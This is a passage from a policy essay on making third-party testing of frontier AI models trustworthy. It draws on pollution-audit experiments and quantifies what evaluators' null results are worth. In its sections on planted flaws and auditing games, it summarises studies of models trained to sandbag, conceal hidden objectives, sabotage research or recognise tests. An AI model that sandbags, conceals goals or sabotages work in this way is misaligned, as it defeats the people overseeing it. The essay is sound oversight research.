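A duty to publish would address the problem at CAISI most directly, because officials could not stop publication without changing the law. It would have to cover every test, including those that found nothing. It should also cover the test criteria, because readers who do not know them cannot tell what a model has passed. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

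Governments would still need to keep some details secret. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluators should explain their methods and that others should in principle be able to repeat a test, but they have not settled what to withhold. Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for dangerous datasets and jailbreak techniques. Under that approach, a government could still publish the model's name, the question, the hours of testing and the result.

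As with a public register, the main risk of giving AISI and CAISI such a duty is that developers would decline voluntary tests. The AI Office is a better place to try it, because a developer that refuses its test can be fined.

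## Taking the choice and pay of the tester away from the developer

A government can keep private evaluators but stop developers from choosing and paying them. The best evidence on how much difference this makes comes from pollution audits in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably selling readings they had never taken.

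In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants of the relevant class around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund they had raised for the study. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit and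 the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants still under the old rules. The auditors did not know their readings might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay. They had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot) from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

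Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

These figures give rough values for sr, the probability that an auditor both detects and reports a violation. Under the old rules, about 44% of back-checked readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% as over, so sr was around 0.35. Under the new rules, it was around 0.86. A report of compliance lowered the probability of a violation from 44% to 34% under the old rules, and from about 38% to 8% under the new ones. This calculation assumes that auditors never reported a violation at a plant that complied.

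Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that the experiment's leaders belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for them.

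### Which part of the reform worked

The 233 plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought the parts would work poorly alone. An auditor who expects back-checks but still needs plants to hire him gains from a reputation for leniency. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can go on inventing readings.

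There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Auditors under the new rules reported markedly higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of them, probably because they realised that checks could happen there too.

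A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. From 2012, when an auditor's three-year term ended, the next one was drawn at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Spending on debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%, as the national government had wanted. The effect was larger in towns where the previous auditor was in his first term and could still hope that the mayor would reappoint him.

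This suggests that random assignment can help without a central fund or back-checks. But the study measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of auditors' reports, and Italian auditors advise towns as well as checking them. The reform also set experience requirements and brought in many new auditors. Vannutelli found that the new auditors accounted for much of the effect in small towns, but the reform also worked in larger towns, where only experienced auditors could serve.

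Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the study, found that the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggested that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors might explain it. The statewide system lacks part of what the researchers tested, so it can't be assumed to reduce false reports by 80%.

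India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will still need a pooled fee, so that plants do not pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits of the riskiest cases.

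### Back-checks when there is no true reading

An engineering college can check an auditor's measurement by measuring the same chimney a week later and comparing the two numbers. A red team that finds nothing has no such number for a second team to check. If the second team also finds nothing, the model may be safe or both teams may have missed a danger. If the second team does find a danger, the first may have hidden it, searched carelessly or been unlucky.

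Pollution also varies from week to week, so an honest auditor's reading can differ from a back-check. Duflo and colleagues could average out such differences because they had more than 1,100 matched pairs of readings. An AI evaluator might test only a few frontier models a year, far too few to distinguish bad luck from dishonesty. The second team must also test the same saved version of the model with the same safeguards, or the developer can blame any difference on an update.

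Back-checks can still deter an evaluator from hiding a danger that it has found. Let g be what the evaluator gains from a false null, for example through future work. Let b be the probability of a back-check, s the back-check's own search power, and F the penalty if the back-check finds the danger. The evaluator gains nothing from a false null if

b × s × F ≥ g

With g at $2 million and one test in ten back-checked, F must be $20 million if back-checks catch every danger, or $40 million if they miss half.

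| Share of tests back-checked | Penalty needed if s = 1 | Penalty needed if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $8 million |
| 100% | $2 million | $4 million |

Few evaluators could pay $40 million. For a nonprofit, the largest realistic penalty may be the loss of future work. If that work is worth $5 million and back-checks miss half of all dangers, 80% of tests would need a back-check.

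Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer makes this much easier because it reduces g. An evaluator that is assigned its next job at random and paid a fixed fee gains little by pleasing the developer. If g falls to $200,000, the same $5 million penalty deters a false null even if only 8% of tests get a back-check. This may be part of why the package in Gujarat worked so well, since random assignment and central pay reduced the gain from lying while back-checks made it riskier.

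A large penalty can also fall on honest teams, because a back-check may find a danger that they missed. With a $20 million penalty, a 10% chance of a back-check that always succeeds, and the usual 30% prior, a team that honestly reports a null faces an expected penalty of about $82,000 if its search power was 0.9, and about $409,000 if it had time to reach only 0.4. The higher expected penalty could usefully lead the team to report that its evidence was insufficient, but it could also lead good evaluators to refuse difficult tests. One remedy is to reserve the full penalty for teams whose own records show that they saw the danger and left it out.

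Back-checkers need a reason to be strict too. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. They had reduced this risk by using engineering colleges certified for a different class of plant, which would never audit the plants in the study. If a few AI evaluators took turns checking each other, each would have a reason to go easy on the team that might check it next. A government tester or a university group outside that rotation would be a better choice.

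### A fund that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund. Each leading developer would contribute in proportion to its investment in general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on it. At the spending levels of the time, that was $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would hold the money and, with advice from industry and civil society, choose and pay the evaluators.

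The fund's contributors could still influence it. Suppose five developers each give $30 million a year, and one threatens to leave after a harsh report. An evaluator that depended on that developer's contract would lose the whole contract, while the fund would lose a fifth of its income. The fund puts less pressure on the evaluator but shifts some of it to the fund's manager, who might gradually choose evaluators who cause fewer arguments. Evaluators who got less work as a result might never know why.

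A compulsory levy would prevent developers from threatening to leave the fund. If contributions have to be voluntary, developers could pay several years in advance and give up any right to a refund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that donors could add money. They also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. They propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money and bring the founding members together. This would get the fund started sooner, but the companies could shape its rules before anyone independent was in charge.

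Even a fund that no single company can influence may be too lenient toward the industry as a whole, because all its contributors want the public to believe that frontier models are safe. Koivula and Tlaie base their proposal on a German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association both inspected and insured its members' boilers, so the members had a reason to want strict inspections, since they shared the cost of any fault the inspectors missed. The victims of a dangerous AI model may be mostly outsiders, so developers would have a similar reason only if they had to pay for much of the harm their models caused. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also call for strong liability laws.

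A fund that pays evaluators also needs a right of access for them. Otherwise, the developer can still veto the choice of evaluator by refusing access.

### Choosing the evaluator by lot

A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each test. It could also collect a fee from the developer and pay the evaluator a fixed amount. The main danger is that a government that wants good news about its AI companies could remove strict evaluators from the list or tell the regulator to ignore the draw. Software like Gujarat's would help protect the draw, and publishing the list before each draw would make removals visible.

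A consortium could assign testers to developers across borders. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that would include both developers and evaluators, coordinate risk evaluations and produce standards. If members' fees paid for the tests, the consortium would hold the money. Developers could then use their membership to influence who tests them, so they should have no vote on the list of testers or the draw that assigns them.

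Assigning evaluators at random would undo the bias that arises when developers replace those who find problems. In the earlier example, random assignment lowers the probability that a system is dangerous after an evaluator finds nothing from 23% to 18%. If only evaluators with strong methods were eligible, that probability would be 8%. Deciding who is eligible can therefore matter more than assigning evaluators at random, and eligibility should depend on evidence that an evaluator can find flaws, such as how many deliberately planted ones it detects.

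When a regulator picks evaluators at random, letting the developer reject even one can greatly reduce the chance of a strict evaluator. Suppose two of ten evaluators are strict. A random draw picks a strict one 20% of the time. If the developer rejects a strict evaluator whenever one is drawn, and the regulator draws again from the other nine, a strict one is chosen only about 2% of the time.

Developers have a serious argument for a veto, since a careless evaluator could leak a model or a trade secret. Requiring every evaluator to pass security checks before joining the list would address much of this concern, and the developer would have to raise its objections before it knew who would test which model. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues discuss ways to protect secrets during the work itself, such as having evaluators work on the company's own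 servers and having public bodies handle tests that need classified information. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it, and over several years, choosing evaluators by draw would expose each company's secrets to more people than using a single long-term evaluator would.

A more basic objection is that there may be too few qualified evaluators to draw from. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six publicly known third-party evaluators of large-scale AI risks in September 2023. Only one, RAND, worked on biological risks, so a draw for a biological test would have had one candidate. The field has grown since, but it is still small, and an evaluator that is good at testing one danger may be unable to test another.

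Steady work at a fair fee could attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use. In Italy, almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list after the reform and made up about 60% of it. Experts in frontier AI are much scarcer than accountants and can earn more working for developers, so a list of AI evaluators would probably grow more slowly. Until it grows, a regulator could appoint the evaluator directly when only one is qualified to test for a given danger. This would lose the protection of a random draw, but the developer still wouldn't choose its own tester.

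### Rotation and the knowledge it loses

Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators who work with a single developer to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must. Rotation limits how much an evaluator can gain from pleasing one client. But rotation alone doesn't stop the developer from paying the evaluator and picking its successor, and under that arrangement leniency can still help a departing evaluator win other clients. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strip dishonest auditors of their licences, yet auditors still produced many false readings.

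Rotation means that each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's models and systems work. Suppose a team finds a danger about once in every 100 hours of searching, and a newcomer spends the first 40 hours learning. In a 100-hour test, a returning team has a 63% chance of finding the danger and a newcomer has a 45% chance. If the newcomer would report everything it found, the returning team's finding of nothing is more informative as long as that team would report at least 71% of what it found. In a 300-hour test, the chances are 95% and 93%, so the returning team would have to report at least 97% of its findings to be as informative. Rotation is therefore better suited to long tests than to short ones.

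In a later version of the Italian study, Vannutelli found that random assignment helped most where mayors had been most likely to capture their auditors, and that it helped more when the new auditor had greater expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. AI evaluators could also rotate gradually, with half of a team leaving each year and the other half staying to teach the newcomers. The fund or regulator should choose the newcomers, since otherwise the old team could pass on its habits as well as its knowledge.

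### Paying more for a confirmed finding

A flat fee gives a team no financial reason to keep looking for a danger. A fund could add a bonus for each serious finding that someone else confirms. A team that found nothing would still get the flat fee and have to publish a report, unlike a bounty hunter.

As with a bounty, a larger bonus makes a longer search worthwhile. If a team finds a danger about once in every 100 hours and each hour costs it $200, a $500,000 bonus makes it worth searching for about 233 hours. If the team has found nothing by then, there is still a 4% probability of danger.

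The bonus in Gujarat rewarded accurate readings, including accurate reports that a plant complied, because the colleges could check both kinds of report. In AI, a second team can reproduce a finding but usually can't confirm that there was nothing to find, so a bonus can usually reward only findings. Such a bonus makes a team's report of finding nothing more believable, but it also gives the team a reason to exaggerate what it does find.

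The confirmation must therefore cover both whether the danger exists and how serious it is. Neither the developer nor the team that found the danger should judge this, so the fund would need a separate panel. Before the test begins, the panel should define which findings earn a bonus. If any jailbreak qualified, teams could find an easy one and stop. A bonus could also tempt an employee who knows of a serious flaw to leave it unfixed and sell the information to the evaluator.

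The fund would have to set the bonus money aside in advance. If bonuses came out of the budget for next year's tests, the fund's manager would have a reason to hope that evaluators found nothing.

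## Planted flaws and repeat tests as measures of how well a team searched

An evaluator chosen by lot by a regulator and paid from a central fund has little reason to hide what it finds, but it may still be bad at finding things. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models to examine. Other researchers had trained two of the models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on some tests. The team wanted to catch both and spent 160 person-hours trying, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was fit to deploy.

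Nobody withheld any findings in this experiment, so the reporting probability r was 1. The clean verdict on Cedar was still wrong, and the researchers could tell only because they knew how Cedar had been made.

### Estimating search power from planted flaws

Planted flaws measure a team's search power, s, directly. If someone secretly plants 20 flaws and the team finds 18, the estimate of s is 90%. Twenty is a small sample, so the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. At the low end, a team would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more, and at the high end, the same chance of finding 18 or fewer.

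The last column of the table shows what a finding of nothing would mean at each end of the interval, assuming the usual 30% prior, full reporting and no false alarms.

| Planted flaws found | 95% interval for s | Probability of danger after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 0% to 18% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 0.5% to 12% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% | 3% to 6% |

A perfect score on five plants is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A reader who needs one figure can average over the possible values of the team's detection rate, s. If all values seemed equally likely before the exercise, finding 18 of 20 plants gives an average of 19/22, or 86%, and a finding of nothing then leaves a 5.5% probability of danger.

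Large samples are expensive. If the team spends 46 hours on each plant, as in the first section's example, 20 plants take 920 hours.

The estimate applies to real flaws only if the plants resemble them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one of three kinds of error in each of 24 statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models for predictions, found the error in 69 of 72 runs. But a simple script written with knowledge of the three kinds found all 24 errors. Astra's high score shows that it can find errors of these kinds, but is little evidence that it can find others. If a team finds 90% of the flaws that resemble the plants but only 30% of the others, and a real flaw is equally likely to be either, its search power is 60%. A finding of nothing then leaves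 a 15% probability of danger, rather than the 4% calculated from the plants alone.

The team must also be unable to tell planted flaws from real ones. Odd behavior may reveal that researchers altered a model for the exercise. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the model-makers therefore trained strange but harmless habits into some of the models, including two of the harmless ones, so that odd behavior alone would not show that a model had a planted flaw.

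Whoever plants the flaws should have no stake in the team's score. A developer that wants its favourite evaluator to look good could plant easy flaws, and a rival evaluator could plant nearly impossible ones.

The exercise needs unflawed models too, because a team that calls every model dangerous will catch every planted flaw. Astra reported many problems besides the planted errors. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang's program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model at all.

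### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group looks for it. Several later games build on the one in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Anthropic published in March 2025. The researchers trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking as a hidden objective, then trained it to conceal this when questioned. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

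Three successes out of four give a 95% interval for s from 19% to 99%. All four teams were looking for the same flaw, so testing a hundred more teams on it would not show how often such teams find a different flaw. People can't replay the game once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* adds that auditors vary in skill and that experts are hard to recruit.

AuditBench avoids these problems by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

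How the researchers had trained a model affected the success rate more than the choice of tool did. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models. On the hardest group, the tools averaged 22%, and none beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An evaluator that measured its search power on the easy group could overstate it several times over. More access to the model did not reliably help. Tools that read the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best ways of prompting it, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered one simple tool, the agent never used it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

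Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in this way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours. The automated auditor's report and scores alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but omitted it when summarising about 2,100 conversations per model.

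This is encouraging for flaws in plain view. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they acknowledge that subtler sabotage would be much harder to detect. Three out of three also gives an interval that starts at 29%. Anthropic planted the flaws, ran the audit and benefits from a good result, although it published the automated auditor's failures.

Models that imitate real weakness are harder to catch. After the team failed with Cedar, Taylor and colleagues gave it another 80 hours and let it train the models. Training on a single correct answer greatly improved Cedar's scores, so the team recognised Cedar as a sandbagger, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggested that the same technique would have exposed the other sandbagger, but the team had not had time to use it on the one test where that model underperformed. The model-makers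 were trying to fool the team, so these flaws may be harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

The largest exercise with human auditors, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), used flaws planted in research projects instead of models. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions. Auditors had 90 minutes per project and help from AI, and they could run their own experiments. A single audit missed about three-quarters of the planted flaws. Auditors who found one flaw sometimes missed others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw, but none of them found the other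 two serious ones.

The next table shows how much evidence a null result would provide at each of these detection rates, again assuming a 30% prior, full reporting and no false alarms. The figures for human audits include partly correct diagnoses.

| Search | Planted flaws found | Probability of danger after a null |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent, chat only | 36% | 22% |
| AI agent, best tool | 58% | 15% |
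| AI agent, hardest models, average over tools | 22% | 25% |
| One human audit of a research project | About a quarter | 24% |
| All human audits of a project combined | About half | 17% |

None of these null results would bring the probability of danger below 5%. A professional red team with weeks of access might do much better than a small AI agent or a 90-minute audit, but it would need a score on planted flaws to show this.

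### Teams that expect to find nothing

Players in an auditing game expect to find something. For example, Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each project had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. A red team that has tested four harmless updates in a row may expect to find nothing in the fifth, and experiments on visual search suggest that this expectation could make it miss more flaws.

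In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images for targets and varied how often the images contained one. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who search for rare targets look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the same effect. Both groups look for targets that appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

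Airports respond by inserting false threats. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then tells him that the threat was false. The screener sees threats more often and gets feedback that ordinary bags almost never provide, and the airport gets an estimate of how likely he is to spot a threat. Experiments give this practice some support. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms.

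If red teamers reacted as strongly as the people in the 2005 experiment, s would fall from 93% to 70%. For an outsider with a 30% prior, this would raise the probability of danger after a null from 3% to 11%. The team's expectation can differ from the outsider's prior. For example, a team inside a company that is sure its model is harmless may search as if the chance of danger were 1%.

The comparison is limited because an airport screener makes a quick decision about each of thousands of similar images, whereas a red teamer spends days on one model and chooses what to try. Deadlines and managers may affect when he stops more than boredom does. Red teamers also find some flaws often. AISI's testers have so far always found a universal jailbreak, so they have no reason to give up early on the next system. The effect is more likely in searches for behaviour that testers have rarely or never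 seen in a real model, such as spontaneous attempts at self-copying.

For those searches, an evaluator could receive models with planted flaws during its ordinary work, without knowing when. This would also give a more realistic estimate of s than an announced game, in which everyone is alert. Someone outside the team would have to keep the list of planted flaws and reveal each one before anyone made a release decision based on it.

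### When a second null adds something

Instead of planting flaws, an evaluator's client could spend the same money on a second team. In an experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. If that holds for AI, a client who already pays for two teams would use planted flaws mainly to measure how well the teams search.

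A second null is most valuable when the second team's chance of missing a flaw does not depend on whether the first team missed it. If each team has a search power of 70%, one null lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 11%, and two independent nulls lower it to 4%. If the second team misses exactly the flaws that the first one misses, its null adds nothing. More generally, the chance that both miss a real flaw is

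(1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s)

where ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for independent teams to 1 for teams that always agree. With ρ at 0.5, two nulls leave an 8% probability of danger.

Repeat tests with the same tool can add almost no information. Liu and Yang had Astra audit each model three times, in separate sessions, and the three runs always agreed about the planted error. They therefore counted the 72 runs as 24 independent results, which reduced the lower bound of their 95% interval for s from 88% to 80%.

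Human auditors differ more from one another, but they still miss many of the same flaws. Shenoy and colleagues had between three and six people audit each project. About half of the flaws escaped every auditor, compared with the quarter or so expected if each audit had the same independent chance of catching each flaw. Some flaws were probably hard for everyone, and the auditors of a project also all received the same two AI-written audits of it. Combining the audits still gives a better result than a single audit, but somebody has to be able to pick the correct diagnoses out of several conflicting reports.

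Some AI auditors identified flaws that no person had found, and people fully identified one flaw that every AI auditor missed. Still, 13 of the 33 planted flaws were not fully identified by any person or AI.

A weaker team that works differently can therefore be a better choice than a second strong team that works the same way. Suppose a team with a 70% chance of finding a danger that exists (s = 70%) finds nothing, which leaves the probability of danger at 11%. If an independent team with an s of only 40% then also finds nothing, the probability falls to 7%. It would stay at 11% if the second team were a perfect copy of the first.

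An outsider can look for several causes of correlation. The second team may use software that the first one built, employ its former staff, or have read its report before starting. Both teams may also rely on the same assumption. For example, if both judge a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought omits its real reasons can mislead both. Working side by side may not help, since having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues.

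Two teams can also measure each other's search power without planted flaws, by comparing what they find. Suppose the first team finds 12 jailbreaks, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so its search power is about 60%, and there are probably around 20 jailbreaks in all. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. If shared tools led both teams to the same easy jailbreaks, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of search power too high. The method also fails when both teams find nothing.

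### What a report must disclose about the search

Most published nulls will come without a score on planted flaws for some time. An outsider then needs enough detail to compare the search with others whose detection rates he knows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the behaviour, and their checks for errors such as sandbagging. It does not ask for the testers' skills or for a list of what the developer refused to allow. A fuller disclosure would include:

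- The hours that people spent on the search, and separately the time they spent preparing. Taylor and colleagues' limit of 160 hours, for example, started only when the team received the models.
- The computing budget, and whether results were still improving when it ran out. In one of AISI's cyber tests, OpenAI notes, a tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the end. Such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.
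- The number of testers and their experience with the danger in question.
- Their access, including the version of the model, its safeguards, and whether they could read its reasoning, examine its internal workings or train it.
- Every method they tried, including those whose results they set aside. Taylor and colleagues' team had a tool that correctly pointed to Cedar during the first 160 hours, but did not trust it.
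- Every method that the developer refused, and every one that the team had no time to try.
- Signs that the model recognised the test. Apollo Research found little evidence that GPT-5.5 sandbagged, but its review of the model's reasoning found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the relevant samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment.

The dates of a red team's access are a worse measure of its effort than the hours it worked. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A reader who knows only this cannot tell whether two people or twenty worked in that time.

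The number of hours a team spent searching is much more informative when the team also has a record of finding planted flaws. If a team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws after spending 50 hours on each, its detection rate on the exponential curve is about 0.018 per hour. A 100-hour test by the same team would then have a search power of 84%, and finding nothing would leave a 6% probability of danger. A 20-hour test would have a search power of 31% and leave a 23% probability. The 100-hour estimates are too optimistic if the team's methods could not have found some of the eight missed flaws however long it searched, so the evaluator should also describe the missed flaws.

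## What laws and standards ask of an independent tester

A law or an industry standard can require testers to disclose how they searched, and it can also set terms that disclosure alone cannot, such as who hires them. A reader can judge each rule by who picks the tester, who pays, what access the rule guarantees, who may publish the result, and what happens if a finding of nothing turns out to be false. Adan and colleagues ask similar questions about control, access and publication because they treat independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not only of the tester.

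### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they meet this obligation by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's main rule on outside testing requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

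The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work, but the developer judges whether the models are similar. Suppose a strong search of the older model found nothing and left a 4% probability of danger, while a model that isn't similar has the usual 30% prior. If developers are right about similarity 95% of the time, the untested model has about a 5% probability of danger. If they are right only 70% of the time, the probability is about 12%.

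Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer picks the evaluators. The Code provides no separate funding for them and describes the access they should get only in general terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must document external evaluations in their report on the model and keep detailed records for at least ten years. The report goes to the EU AI Office, but the public may see only a high-level summary, so the Office may be able to judge how thoroughly the evaluators searched when the public cannot. The Code sets no penalty for an evaluator who reports no problems when there are some, although the Office can test the model itself.

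### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed in 2026 as SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The act defines these developers as companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to third-party verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the act's biggest departure from the California and New York laws, which leave developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

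The act requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, but does not have to search a model for dangers. A clean audit is therefore evidence that the developer did what it had promised, and its value depends on how much the developer promised.

Suppose a framework requires tests that would find 40% of dangers, and the company reports that it found none. An outsider who initially put the probability of danger at 30% thinks there is a 70% chance that the company ran the tests properly, and that if it didn't, it would have missed any danger. The report lowers the outsider's estimate to 24%, and a trustworthy audit that confirms that the company ran the tests properly lowers it only to 20%. If the required tests would find 90% of dangers, the same audit lowers the estimate from 14% to 4%.

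Some AI companies' current promises about external testing would give an auditor little to check. Charnock and colleagues quote policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible". A company could use no outside testers for a year and still argue that it had kept such a promise.

The developer picks and pays the auditor but may not tie payment to the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The act also doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or stop them from replacing one after a harsh report, so auditors still have an incentive to please the client in order to be hired again.

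The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the act. It may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets while still letting the auditor see them, though they could slow the work.

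Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers should usually know when something is missing. The act gives the auditor no right to publish separately, and even the state attorney general's right to the report is subject to these redactions. The report must describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, but does not have to give the hours worked. The lead auditor must sign it.

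The act provides no fine for an auditor who wrongly clears a company. The state can fine the developer for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company covered, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would cost it less than a day's revenue. If the state had a 50% chance of proving a first violation, the expected fine would be at most $500,000. The fine alone would then deter only false statements worth less than that to the company, though bad publicity could cost it far more.

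### California's proposals and the White House accord

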